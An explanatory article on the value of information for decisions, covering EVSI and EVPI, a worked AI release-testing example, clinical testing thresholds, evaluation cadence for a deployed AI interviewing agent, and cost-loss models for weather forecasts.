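# The value of forecasts and pre-deployment tests for decisions

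## What a forecast or test is worth to someone who has to decide

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better someone can expect to do by seeing a piece of evidence before choosing than by choosing without it. Statisticians worked out the concept around 1960 for business problems, such as how many items to inspect before accepting a delivery. It applies to any evidence that arrives before a choice, such as a weather forecast, a market survey, the trial of a drug before a regulator approves it, or the evaluation of an AI system before its developer releases it. A forecast can be careful and correct and still be worth nothing to someone who would have done the same thing without it. The value of forecasts therefore depends on the decision as well as on how often the forecaster is right.

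### The parts of a decision problem

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) describes decision problems in a way that fits most of the cases in this field. A decision-maker has to pick one action from a list, and how each action turns out depends on the state of the world, which the decision-maker does not know. Each pairing of an action with a state has a payoff, a number for how good or bad that outcome would be. The decision-maker also has a prior, which is a probability for each state before seeing new evidence. The natural starting point for a prior is the base rate, which is how often the event occurs in the relevant class of cases.

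The signal is any forecast, test result or finding that the decision-maker can see before acting. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the signal to give the posterior, which is the probability of each state given that signal. The decision-maker then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff under the posterior.

Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a buyer who can accept or reject a lot of 1,000 manufactured items. The state is the number of defective items in the lot. The buyer may inspect a sample, and the signal is the number of defective items in that sample. If inspection destroys an item, the cost of the test includes the good items destroyed.

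Payoffs need not be money. In another of their examples, the director of a clinic chooses between an old drug and a new one and measures payoffs in patients cured. If the new drug has bad side effects, the director can lower its cure rate in the calculation to allow for them. The calculation requires a single scale on which drawbacks and benefits can be added together and twice as much is twice as good.

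Suppose a developer must either release a system or hold it back (the release example). Releasing a safe system gains $10 million, releasing an unsafe one loses $200 million, and holding it back gains nothing. The developer's prior probability that the system is unsafe is 10%. The developer can run a test that flags 80% of unsafe systems (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of safe ones (its specificity).

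### Calculating the value

Without the test, releasing has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 and holding has a payoff of 0, so the developer holds. The test is useful only if it raises the expected payoff above 0.

Now suppose that the developer runs the test. Out of 100 systems like this one, the results would on average look like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
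| Pass | 81 | 2 | 83 |
| Flag | 9 | 8 | 17 |

After a pass, the probability that the system is unsafe drops from 10% to 2 in 83, or 2.4%. Releasing is then worth about 4.9 on average, more than the 0 from holding. After a flag, the probability rises to 8 in 17, or 47%. Releasing would then lose about 89 on average, so the developer holds. Releasing on a pass and holding on a flag has an expected payoff of 81% of 10 minus 2% of 200, or 8.1 − 4 = 4.1. Without the test, the best expected payoff was 0, so the test is worth 4.1.

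The same steps work for any problem with a list of actions and a list of states. For each possible result, find the action with the best expected payoff under the posterior. Average those best payoffs, weighting each by the probability of the result. Then subtract the best expected payoff under the prior. In symbols, with $a$ for actions, $\theta$ for states, $z$ for signals and $u(a,\theta)$ for payoffs:

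$$\text{EVSI} = \sum_z P(z)\,\max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid z)\,u(a,\theta)\;-\;\max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,u(a,\theta)$$

EVSI stands for expected value of sample information. Raiffa and Schlaifer used the word "sample" because they had inspection samples in mind. They called the reasoning preposterior analysis, since the decision-maker works out beforehand what each posterior would be and what to do about it. The two terms in the EVSI formula differ in where the maximum is taken, because a decision-maker who has the signal can choose a different action for each result, while one without it must choose a single action for all of them.

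EVSI is an average, so a test with positive EVSI can still leave the developer worse off in a particular case. In 2 of the 100 cases above, the test passes an unsafe system and the developer loses 200 that it would have kept without testing. These losses aren't a reason to reject the test, because the plan's expected value already includes them (they are the 4 in 8.1 − 4). An outsider can therefore learn little from a single bad release about whether the test was worth running.

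### Perfect information as a ceiling

The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is what it would be worth to learn the true state for certain before acting:

$$\text{EVPI} = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,\max_a u(a,\theta)\;-\;\max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,u(a,\theta)$$

In the release example, a developer with perfect information would release the 90% of systems that are safe, gaining 10 on each, and hold the rest. This gives an average of 9 per system, compared with 0 for holding everything, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 9, and no real test of this system can be worth more than that.

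The actual test falls 4.9 short of the ceiling, and the whole gap can be calculated from the table. Out of every 100 systems, the developer holds back 9 safe ones and forgoes 10 on each, which lowers the average value by 0.9. It also releases 2 unsafe ones, which lowers the average by 4. Missed dangers therefore reduce the test's value more than four times as much as false alarms do here, even though false alarms are more common.

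EVPI is much easier to compute than EVSI because it needs no error rates and no Bayes' rule, so Raiffa and Schlaifer advised computing it first and rejecting every test that costs more than the EVPI. A developer that already has the test above faces a tighter limit, the remaining shortfall, and should pay at most 4.9 more for any better test.

They "would give better than even money" that someone had already printed any particular formula in the book, and they named Wald, Blackwell and Savage among the people to whom they owed most. Five years later, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard asked how much someone should pay a clairvoyant. In his example, a construction firm is bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, and he asked how much it would be worth to the firm to learn the lowest rival bid.

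Suppose, using round numbers that are not Howard's, that the firm expects the work to cost 80 and thinks the lowest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120. A higher bid earns more if it wins but wins less often. If the firm doesn't know the rival bid, its best bid is 100, which wins half the time and earns 20 when it wins, for an expected profit of 10. If it knew the rival bid, it would bid just below it every time and earn 20 on average. Knowing the rival bid is therefore worth 10, which doubles the firm's expected profit, even though the firm remains just as uncertain about its own costs.

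### What a real test costs, and how far to trust the sum

EVSI does not include the cost of the test. Subtracting the expected cost gives what Raiffa and Schlaifer called the expected net gain of sampling, and the test is worth running only if this is positive. If testing costs the developer 1.5, counting staff time and the delay to release, the net gain is 2.6. If it costs 5, which is more than the EVSI of 4.1, the developer should skip the test and hold the system, even though 5 is well below the EVPI of 9.

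*Information Gathering as a Strategy*, a set of MIT lecture slides by de Neufville, gives the example of someone deciding whether to wear a raincoat when the chance of rain is 40%. Wearing it is worth 5 if it rains and −2 if it stays dry. Going without is worth −10 if it rains and 4 if it stays dry. With no forecast, the better choice is the raincoat, with an expected value of 0.8. A perfect forecast would raise that to 4.4, so EVPI is 3.6. Following a forecast that is right 70% of the time, whether or not it rains, brings 1.52 on average, so that forecast is worth 0.72. (The slides give 0.74 because of rounding.) As in the release example, the cautious option is the better choice without evidence, and the signal is valuable because it sometimes makes the less cautious option reasonable.

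De Neufville's rule of thumb for real projects is to reject any test that costs more than half of EVPI, since real tests are never close to perfect. The release test is worth 46% of its EVPI and the rain forecast only 20%, so paying half of EVPI would be too much for either. The rule can quickly identify bad purchases, but a test priced below the limit still needs the full calculation.

He also tells his students to be sceptical of that full calculation, because someone has to assume the probability of each test result, and the answer can be wrong even when the mathematics is right. In the release example, the test's value falls from 4.1 to 0.1 if it catches 60% of unsafe systems instead of 80%. A developer that overrates its test by 20 percentage points could therefore pay a lot for almost nothing. EVPI does not depend on the test's sensitivity, which is a good reason to calculate it first,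 but it still depends on the prior and the payoffs, which are also guesses.

### Accuracy, informativeness and decision value

People often judge a test by its accuracy, the share of cases in which its verdict matches the truth. They can also judge it by its informativeness, meaning how far its results move beliefs. A standard measure of informativeness, from information theory, is the average uncertainty that a result removes, in bits (one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss). Accuracy and informativeness both differ from decision value, and the three can rank tests quite differently.

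The developer in the release example might choose among three tests, all at the 10% prior. The first passes every system. The second is the test from the example. The third is a narrow test that never flags a safe system but catches only half of the unsafe ones.

| Test | Accuracy | Uncertainty removed | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | 90% | 0 bits | 0 |
| Release example | 89% | 0.16 bits | 4.1 |
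| Narrow test | 95% | 0.19 bits | 0 |

A test that passes every system is right 90% of the time because 90% of systems are safe. It is more accurate than the real test, but it is useless for deciding which systems to deploy because it gives the same result for all of them.

The narrow test is the more interesting failure, because it is a real source of evidence. A flag from it proves that the system is unsafe, and a pass cuts the probability of danger roughly in half, from 10% to 5.3%. But 5.3% is still too high. Releasing after a pass would gain 9 on average from the safe systems and lose 10 on the unsafe ones, for a net −1. The developer therefore holds after a flag and holds after a pass, just as it would have done with no test. The narrow test wins on accuracy and on bits, and a developer with these payoffs should pay nothing for it. (By the average shift in percentage points, it is the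 less informative of the two real tests, at 9 points against 12.6. So even informativeness depends on the choice of yardstick.)

Similarly, in the release example, a flag raises the developer's probability from 10% to 47%, but the developer was going to hold anyway, so the flag doesn't change the decision. All of the test's value comes from a pass, which lowers the probability by less than eight points but leads the developer to release. Raiffa and Schlaifer made the general point that a result has no value if it leaves the prior choice in place.

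A test therefore has no single value. The same test, with the same error rates, would be worth a different amount to a developer that stood to lose only 20 from an unsafe release. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that statisticians treated the numbers .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe", as if one standard of evidence could suit every decision. They wanted people to write down the stakes and the prior and use those to determine how much evidence was enough. That takes judgement, but they thought the conventional cut-offs hid the judgement that people were already making.

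### The assumption behind the calculation

All of these calculations assume that the decision affects neither the state of the world nor the test's error rates. Raiffa and Schlaifer built this assumption into their set-up by describing a decision problem as a game against a fictitious player called chance. The decision-maker chooses a test, chance produces a result, the decision-maker chooses an action, and chance then reveals the state. The decision-maker controls only the test and the action, and the prior is the same whichever test they choose.

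This assumption holds for the raincoat, because taking a coat doesn't change the chance of rain. In the release example, it means that neither testing the system nor releasing it changes whether the system is unsafe. It also means that the test catches 80% of unsafe systems whether or not the developer uses the result to decide on release. Later sections drop this assumption.

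## When a result can change the decision

The value of a test depends on the decision-maker's prior and on whether they can still act when the result arrives. The test in the release example is worth 4.1 at a 10% prior. It would be worth nothing to a developer with a prior of 0.2% or 50%, because no result would change either developer's decision. It would also be worth nothing to a developer that had already released the system and could not take it back.

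### The range of priors in which a test matters

Let $p$ be the prior probability that the system is unsafe. The developer has three plans worth considering. Releasing without a test has an expected payoff of $10(1-p) - 200p$, or $10 - 210p$. Holding has a payoff of 0. If the developer releases only after a pass, it releases 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, so its expected payoff is $9(1-p) - 40p$, or $9 - 49p$.

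Following the test beats releasing untested when $9 - 49p > 10 - 210p$, which requires a prior above 1 in 161, or about 0.6%. It beats holding when $9 - 49p > 0$, which requires a prior below 9 in 49, or about 18.4%. Outside that range, the developer does better by ignoring the test.

Bayes' rule gives the same limits. The decision threshold is a 1 in 21 (4.76%) probability of danger, where releasing and holding are equally good. An unsafe system is eight times as likely as a safe one to be flagged, so a flag multiplies the odds of danger by eight. If the prior is below 0.6%, the probability stays under the threshold even after a flag, so the developer releases whatever the result. If the prior is above 18.4%, the probability stays over the threshold even after a pass, so the developer holds whatever the result.

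| Prior | Best payoff without the test | Payoff from following the test | Value of the test | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9.58 (release) | 8.90 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 5.80 (release) | 8.02 | 2.22 | 4.00 |
| 4.76% | 0 (either) | 6.67 | 6.67 | 9.52 |
| 10% | 0 (hold) | 4.10 | 4.10 | 9.00 |
| 50% | 0 (hold) | −15.50 | 0 | 5.00 |

The test is worth most when the prior probability of danger is at the decision threshold, where the developer has no reason to prefer either action, rather than at 50%, where it is most uncertain whether the system is safe. At 50%, perfect information would be worth 5, but a pass from this test only lowers the probability of danger to 18.2%, which is not low enough to change the decision. The test's value falls by 1.61 for each percentage point the prior is below the threshold and by 0.49 for each point above it.

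Other tests have other ranges. The narrow test from the previous section, which never flags a safe system, matters at any prior up to 9.1%, so a developer at 10% is just outside its range. At 0.2% the ranking reverses. The release test is worth nothing, while the narrow test is worth 0.2, because a flag from it is proof. (All of these limits take the error rates as known, and for rare harms a test of ordinary size may leave them very uncertain.)

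Charging for the test narrows the range of priors at which it is worth running. If the release test costs 1.5, that range is about 1.6% to 15.3%. At a cost of 5, it is 3.7% to 8.2%, and above 6.67 no developer with these payoffs should buy the test.

A test that is worthless alone can still be useful as part of a series. Suppose the prior probability of danger is 30%. One pass lowers it to 8.7%, which is still too high for release, so the developer holds the system whatever the result. But if the developer can run a second test with the same error rates and release only after two passes, the expected payoff is 5.67 from safe systems minus 2.4 from unsafe ones. The pair is therefore worth 3.27, although either test alone is worth 0. This assumes the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests miss the same unsafe systems, the second pass provides no further evidence of safety.

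### Testing thresholds in medicine

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. If the probability is below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The doctor should test only if the probability is between the two, and then use the result to decide whether to treat.

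De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, set out the formulas in a review of work on tuberculosis. Write $H$ for the harm of treating a healthy patient, $B$ for the benefit of treating a sick one, and $Se$ and $Sp$ for sensitivity and specificity:

$$p_{\text{test}} = \frac{(1-Sp)\,H}{(1-Sp)\,H + Se\,B} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{test-treat}} = \frac{Sp\,H}{Sp\,H + (1-Se)\,B}$$

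In the release example, holding the system back is the treatment and being unsafe is the disease. Holding back a safe system loses 10, so $H$ is 10, and holding back an unsafe one saves 200, so $B$ is 200. The formulas then give 1/161 and 9/49, the limits derived above.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter adapted from a 1986 article by Sox, describes patients with typical angina, who have a 90% chance of coronary artery disease before any test. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment at a probability well below 76%, so neither result can change their decision to treat.

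The limits depend on the treatment threshold, and doctors don't always use the calculated one. For tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues calculated thresholds of around a 2% to 3% probability of disease, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors find it worse to harm a patient with an unnecessary drug than to leave a disease untreated and have it harm the patient.

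This disagreement changes who should get a test. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, which is within the range the review gives for rapid molecular tests. For a doctor who treats once the chance of tuberculosis reaches 3%, the result can change the decision if the patient's chance before the test is between about 0.1% and 13%. For a doctor who treats at 30%, the range is about 1.6% to 68%. If a patient has a 25% chance of tuberculosis, the first doctor should treat at once and the second should test. A health service that buys tests using calculated thresholds could therefore misjudge how useful they will be to its own doctors.

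A change of plan also has to be an improvement. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* advises against a test whose result would change the treatment without benefiting the patient, so judging a test also requires evidence about the treatment. Sometimes a result changes the decision largely by chance. Manufacturers often approve a process if its measured capability index, a score for how reliably it stays within specification, is at least 1.33. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves that under standard conditions a process whose true score is exactly at the pass mark passes about half the time, even with a very large sample. This does no harm if approving and rejecting are equally good at 1.33, but it can be expensive if the mark is only a convention.

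### The ability to act on a finding

Even a developer whose prior is in the right range gains nothing from a test if it can't act on the result. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, a preliminary working paper, study this condition for a firm that has deployed an AI agent and can pay people to review samples of its work and engineers to repair it. They prove that reviewing has no value if the firm can't make repairs or if it fixed its repair schedule in advance. The firm's losses depend only on how reliable the agent is and what repairs it gets, so the findings can affect losses only by changing the repairs.

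More repair capacity doesn't always make findings more valuable. In one example, an agent has exactly one of two equally likely faults. The fault costs the firm 10, and each repair costs 1.

| Repairs the firm can make | Expected gain without the finding | Expected gain with it | Value of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

When a firm suspects two faults but only one is real, it gains a lot from finding out which if it can make only one repair, because it would otherwise have to guess. With the budget to repair both, it saves only the cost of the unnecessary repair by finding out. The firm therefore has to set its evaluation and repair budgets together, since the value of each depends on the size of the other.

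Zhang and Esposito also examined the records of an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for micro1, a recruitment firm. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews against a checklist covering nine areas, including delays, interruptions and sound quality. New findings arrived about every two weeks, but in the same five months the firm made only three releases that changed how the agent behaved with real candidates. This suggests that findings came faster than repairs, though the record would look the same if the firm had chosen to bundle its repairs into a few large releases.

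The reviewers also differed in how strictly they scored. When two of them scored interviews from the same batches, one's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than the other's. The stricter reviewer joined in May, and his lower scores hid the agent's improvement. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the average adjusted for reviewer rose by 0.102. A manager relying on the raw scores could have concluded that the repairs weren't working and changed course unnecessarily.

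The study does not show how much evaluation improved the agent, because the firm evaluated it throughout and there is no comparison without evaluation. The agent did get better, and support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, but the engineers might have made the same repairs without the scores. No entry in the change log cites an evaluation finding. Code changes were also no more likely to come within a week of new scores than chance would predict, although by the study's own calculation this check would often miss a real effect. The study recommends that firms record which finding prompted each repair and deliberately vary how much evaluation they do.

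Without a causal estimate, a manager can still work out how much of the drop in tickets the evaluation programme must have caused to pay for itself. Reviewers cost $7,806 a month, and by September the firm was getting about 428 fewer interview tickets a month than it would have if the ratio of interview to technical tickets had stayed at its May level. If each ticket costs $100 to handle, the programme pays for itself if it caused at least 18% of that reduction. This calculation leaves out the engineers' time, and the firm's savings looked much smaller in early summer. Still, a manager may find it easier to judge whether the programme caused a fifth of the reduction than to estimate its full return.

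An organisation that can act on a result may still not do so. Some city governments have ignored the results of their own trials.

### Better prediction or more capacity

Many public services have to choose between improving their forecasts and helping more people. An employment office, for example, could pay for a better forecast of who will be out of work for a long time, or hire caseworkers to screen more jobseekers. If 15% of jobseekers are at risk and the office can screen only 5%, it will reach at most a third of those at risk, even with a perfect forecast.

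*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the two investments using the prediction-access ratio. This is the benefit of a small increase in capacity divided by the benefit of an equally small increase in $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecast explains. The benefit is the increase in the share of at-risk people whom the office screens. If the ratio is 3, the office should buy capacity unless an extra percentage point of capacity costs more than three times as much as an extra point of $R^2$.

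In their mathematical model, the ratio is at least 1 when the forecast explains between 15% and 85% of the variation, the at-risk group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the office can't screen more people than are at risk. Better prediction is worth more at the two extremes, which is why they call it a "first and last-mile effort". When a forecast explains almost nothing, the first improvements help a lot. When it is nearly perfect and the office has just enough capacity for everyone at risk, only the few remaining errors are left to fix.

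In German records of about 554,000 spells of unemployment, a forecast explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for such forecasts. If an employment office screened the quarter of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells, it would reach 56% of those who stayed out of work for more than a year. To reach 75%, it would need to screen around 40% of all jobseekers, about 25 percentage points more than the share who stayed out of work that long. A far simpler forecast that fits on a single sheet of paper did only 1% to 8% worse.

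These results assume that screening someone who didn't need it does no harm. That is reasonable for an interview with a caseworker, but not for the release example, where holding back a safe system means a loss of 10. The general result also relies on bell-shaped distributions of outcomes and errors. A follow-up paper, *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026), replaces the general model with calculations from a programme's own data. A planner simulates how well the programme would do with different capacities, data and levels of support, then compares the gain from each improvement with its cost. The planner should then move money to where another dollar would do more good.

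They conclude that no general theory can fully predict which investment matters most. One study they cite found that early warning systems in Wisconsin schools could deliver much of their value without predicting each student's risk. Another found that choosing individual tenants for eviction prevention worked much better than choosing neighbourhoods. The 2025 result is a good reason to check whether limited capacity is the main constraint before paying for a better forecast, but a programme needs its own data to decide.

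### How often to test again

A deployed system can change after someone tests it, and so can its users. Zhang and Esposito derive a formula for the best number of weeks between evaluations, $h^*$:

$$h^* = \sqrt{\frac{2\,c(n)}{\kappa\, q}}$$

Here $c(n)$ is the cost of reviewing a batch of $n$ sessions. The drift rate $q$ is the variance that unrecorded changes add to the agent's reliability each week. The term $\kappa$ is how much each unit of uncertainty (also measured as a variance) costs the firm per week through worse repair decisions. It increases with the number of sessions the agent handles and the cost of each failure, and depends on how sharply the failure rate curves as reliability changes.

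The formula comes from minimising the total cost per week:

$$\frac{c(n)}{h} + \kappa\left(P_0 + \frac{q h}{2}\right)$$

The first term is the cost of reviewing, spread over the $h$ weeks between batches. $P_0$ is the uncertainty that remains just after a batch, and $qh/2$ is the average extra uncertainty that accumulates before the next one. A longer interval lowers the weekly cost of reviewing, but the firm then relies on older evidence.

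Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch costs $4,500, $q$ is 0.01 and $\kappa$ is $100,000. The best interval is then three weeks, with the firm spending $1,500 a week on reviewing and losing an average of $1,500 a week because its evidence is ageing. These two costs are always equal at the best interval. The best interval grows with the square root of the batch cost, so a batch that costs four times as much should only double the interval.

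The short formula works when batches are large enough that sampling error is small compared with the drift between them, and when the firm can make whatever repairs the findings show are needed. A firm that changes its agent only three times in five months may therefore test too often if it follows the formula.

Zhang and Esposito didn't have all the costs needed to calculate the best interval for the interviewing agent, so they estimated how long its evidence stayed useful. Uncertainty grows to $D$, the smallest change the firm cares about, after $(D^2 - P_0)/q$ weeks. They set $D$ to 0.20 standard deviations, the largest change they saw around any deploy, and got about five weeks. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21 weeks.

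The agent's scores also moved in a few jumps, and one of the largest came in late May with no deploy to explain it. Once the analysis accounted for that jump and for the deploys, the estimated drift in the overall score fell to zero. Five weeks is therefore a poor guide to when evidence about this agent will next go out of date. A firm can at least test again after every deploy, since it knows when those happen.

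### Timing and delay

A result that arrives after an irreversible decision cannot change it, though it may help with the next one. For example, de Rooij and colleagues explain that doctors treating tuberculosis often have to decide before laboratory culture results are available, because cultures take so long.

Suppose the gain from releasing a safe system shrinks while the developer waits for a test result, perhaps because competitors release first, but the loss from releasing an unsafe one stays at 200. At a 10% prior, the developer would hold without the test, so it loses nothing by waiting. The test keeps some value until the gain falls from 10 to about 4.9, when even a pass no longer justifies releasing. At a 2% prior, the developer could release immediately for an expected value of 5.8, so it should wait only if a safe release will still gain at least 7.5 when the result arrives.

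Holding the system keeps the option of releasing it later, whereas a release may be hard to undo. De Neufville describes deciding to collect information as deciding to build flexibility into a project, because the results are useful only if the plan can still change. A test result can therefore still be useful after release if the developer can partly reverse the release. Suppose a developer with a 2% prior releases at once, gets the test result when half of the gains and losses are still to come, and withdraws the system if the test flags it. The late result is worth 1.11, half of what it would have been worth before release. Releasing first is then better if the delay itself would have lost more than 1.11.

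In medicine, delay can also move the decision threshold. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the treatment threshold changes as a patient improves or deteriorates. De Rooij and colleagues report estimates from a study that asked clinicians what they would do for hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For a stable hospital patient, a rapid test was useful at any probability of disease between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient, the range was 0.08% to 23%. A stable patient with a 30% chance of tuberculosis should therefore have the test, but if the same patient becomes unstable, the doctor should start treatment without waiting for the result.

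In one case in the micro1 records, evidence arrived early enough to be useful. The firm tried out changes on a separate channel before deploying them, and reviewers scored the interviews on it too. Their average rating there fell from 8.5 out of 10 in mid-May to 2.9 at the end of June, while engineers were testing new ways to reconnect dropped calls. The checklist scores barely moved, so only the reviewers' overall impressions revealed the problem. Zhang and Esposito report that the fault never reached production. The engineers had reversed one of the changes in late June, but the records don't show whether the ratings or their own tests led them to do so.

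## Measuring a forecast against the base rate

A developer that tests its own system can work out the test's value from its own payoffs. But a weather service issues the same forecast to thousands of people with different amounts at stake, and some of them may be worse off for following it. Meteorologists use the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century, to find out which ones. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) credit Allan Murphy, a pioneer in checking probability forecasts against outcomes, with methods for measuring a forecast's value.

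### The cost-loss model

Suppose frost occurs on a fraction $o$ of nights, the base rate. A grower who has not protected the crop loses $L$ when frost comes. Protecting it costs $C$, whether or not there is a frost. If protection saves only part of the crop, $L$ includes only that part. The grower's cost-loss ratio is $\alpha = C/L$.

A grower who knows only the base rate can protect every night, at a cost of $C$ per night, or never protect, at an average cost of $oL$. Protecting every night is cheaper if $C/L$ is below $o$. With perfect forecasts, the grower would pay $C$ only on frosty nights, an average of $oC$.

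A real yes/no forecast falls somewhere between the two. Let $H$ be the hit rate, the share of frosts that the forecaster warns of, and let $F$ be the false alarm rate, the share of frost-free nights with a warning. (In the language of testing, $H$ is sensitivity and $F$ is one minus specificity.) A grower who follows the forecast pays $C$ after every warning and loses $L$ in every frost without one:

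$$E_{\text{forecast}} = C\,[\,oH + (1-o)F\,] + L\,o(1-H)$$

Relative value, $V$, is the saving from following the forecast divided by the saving from perfect forecasts, with both measured against the best that the grower could do from the base rate alone. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, divides everything by $L$ to get:

$$V = \frac{\min(\alpha, o) - \alpha\,[\,oH + (1-o)F\,] - o(1-H)}{\min(\alpha, o) - o\alpha}$$

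$V$ is 0 for a forecast that does no better than the base rate and 1 for a perfect one. Forecasters still use it. For example, *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, reports the model's $V$ over a range of cost-loss ratios.

The same formula applies to the release example, with $C = 10$ and $L = 210$. The cost-loss ratio is 1 in 21, which is the developer's decision threshold, and $V$ is 0.46, which is the test's share of EVPI.

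### One forecast, four users

In this example, frost occurs on 10% of nights (the base rate), and a forecast warns of frost before 70% of frosts (the hit rate) and on 10% of frost-free nights (the false alarm rate). Over 1,000 nights, there are 70 frosts with a warning, 30 without one and 90 false alarms. Four growers would each lose 100 if frost hit their unprotected crops, but they pay different amounts for protection. The table gives their average costs per night.

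| C/L | Best plan without the forecast | Cost of that plan | Cost of following the forecast | Cost with perfect forecasts | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Always protect | 2 | 3.32 | 0.2 | −0.73 |
| 0.1 | Either | 10 | 4.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | Never protect | 10 | 7.8 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | Never protect | 10 | 11 | 5 | −0.20 |

Two of the four growers would do better to ignore the forecast. The grower with the cheapest protection would save 1,680 by leaving the crop uncovered on the 840 nights without a warning, but would lose 3,000 to the 30 frosts the forecaster missed. The grower with the most expensive protection would spend 8,000 responding to 160 warnings and avoid only 7,000 in losses.

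This happens even though the forecast is skilful. Frost is about twelve times as likely after a warning (44%) as without one (3.6%). But a grower whose protection costs half of the potential loss would still not be justified in protecting after a warning, while one whose protection costs a fiftieth of the loss should protect even without a warning. The forecast can help only growers whose cost-loss ratios are between 3.6% and 44%. The same calculation gave the range of priors in which the release test matters, but here the base rate is fixed and the stakes vary.

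In the standard case, the value of information is never negative because people are assumed to ignore signals that don't help them. $V$ can be negative, with no lower limit, because it measures what happens to people who follow the forecast whether or not it helps them.

The formula for $V$ splits into two simpler ones, depending on what the grower would do without the forecast:

$$V = H - \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1-o}{o}\,F \quad (\alpha \ge o) \qquad\qquad V = (1-F) - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{o}{1-o}\,(1-H) \quad (\alpha \le o)$$

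A grower who would never protect without a forecast gains from hits and loses from false alarms, which hurt more as protection gets more expensive. For a grower who would otherwise always protect, the gains come from nights when they can safely skip protection, and the losses come from missed frosts, which hurt more as protection gets cheaper. $V$ therefore falls as the cost-loss ratio moves away from the base rate in either direction. When the two are equal, the fractions cancel and both formulas give $H - F$, which is 0.6 here.

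As with the release test, the forecast's value peaks for a user who would do equally well with either action without the signal. Meteorologists call $H - F$ the Peirce skill score and use it to measure a forecast's skill, but it gives the forecast's value only for that user.

Rare events make it much harder for a forecast to be worth following. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives the condition that the hit rate must meet for a user who would otherwise never protect:

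$$\frac{H}{F} > \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1-o}{o}$$

If an event happens on one day in 1,000 and the user's cost-loss ratio is 0.1, following a forecaster's warnings saves money on average only if the hit rate is more than 111 times the false alarm rate. Even a forecaster who never misses an event can raise false alarms on no more than 0.9% of days without one. Forecasters also tend to catch a smaller share of events as those events become more extreme. Once the hit rate falls below the cost-loss ratio, following the warnings saves money on average only if the forecaster warns less often than the event occurs.

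### Probabilities let each user choose a threshold

A forecaster who issues a yes/no warning has already decided how likely frost must be before people should act, and that threshold can suit only some of them. If the forecaster gives a probability $p$ instead, each user can compare the cost of protecting, $C$, with the average cost of not protecting, $pL$. Protecting is cheaper when $p$ is greater than $C/L$, so each user's cost-loss ratio is their decision threshold.

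Suppose the frost forecaster starts publishing probabilities: 1% on 600 nights, 10% on 240, 22% on 100 and 80% on 60. The probabilities are calibrated, so frost occurs on 1% of the 1% nights, 10% of the 10% nights and so on. The forecaster used to issue a warning on the 22% and 80% nights.

| C/L | Protects when the chance is at least | Average cost | V with probabilities | V with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
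| 0.02 | 10% | 1.4 | 0.33 | −0.73 |
| 0.1 | 22% | 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 7.0 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 8.2 | 0.36 | −0.20 |

The grower with a ratio of 0.1 gains nothing from the change, because the old warnings already used a suitable threshold. The other three gain. Calibrated probabilities can't make a user who applies the right threshold worse off on average, because the user picks the cheaper action for each group of nights and can always do what they would have done without a forecast.

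Just two calibrated probabilities would have prevented the losses. If the forecaster had announced 44% instead of "frost" and 3.6% instead of "no frost", the growers at 0.02 and 0.5 would have known to stick with their usual plans, for a $V$ of 0. The finer probabilities also let both growers find nights when changing the plan is worthwhile.

### Single and ensemble forecasts in practice

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions and uses the share of runs that produce an event as the event's probability. Richardson compared this ensemble with a single run from the best estimate of current conditions. The comparison used five-day-ahead forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day, across the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. For users with a cost-loss ratio of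 about 0.3, the single forecast delivered up to 40% of the value of a perfect one. It had no value for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble was more valuable to every user and was useful over a much wider range of ratios.

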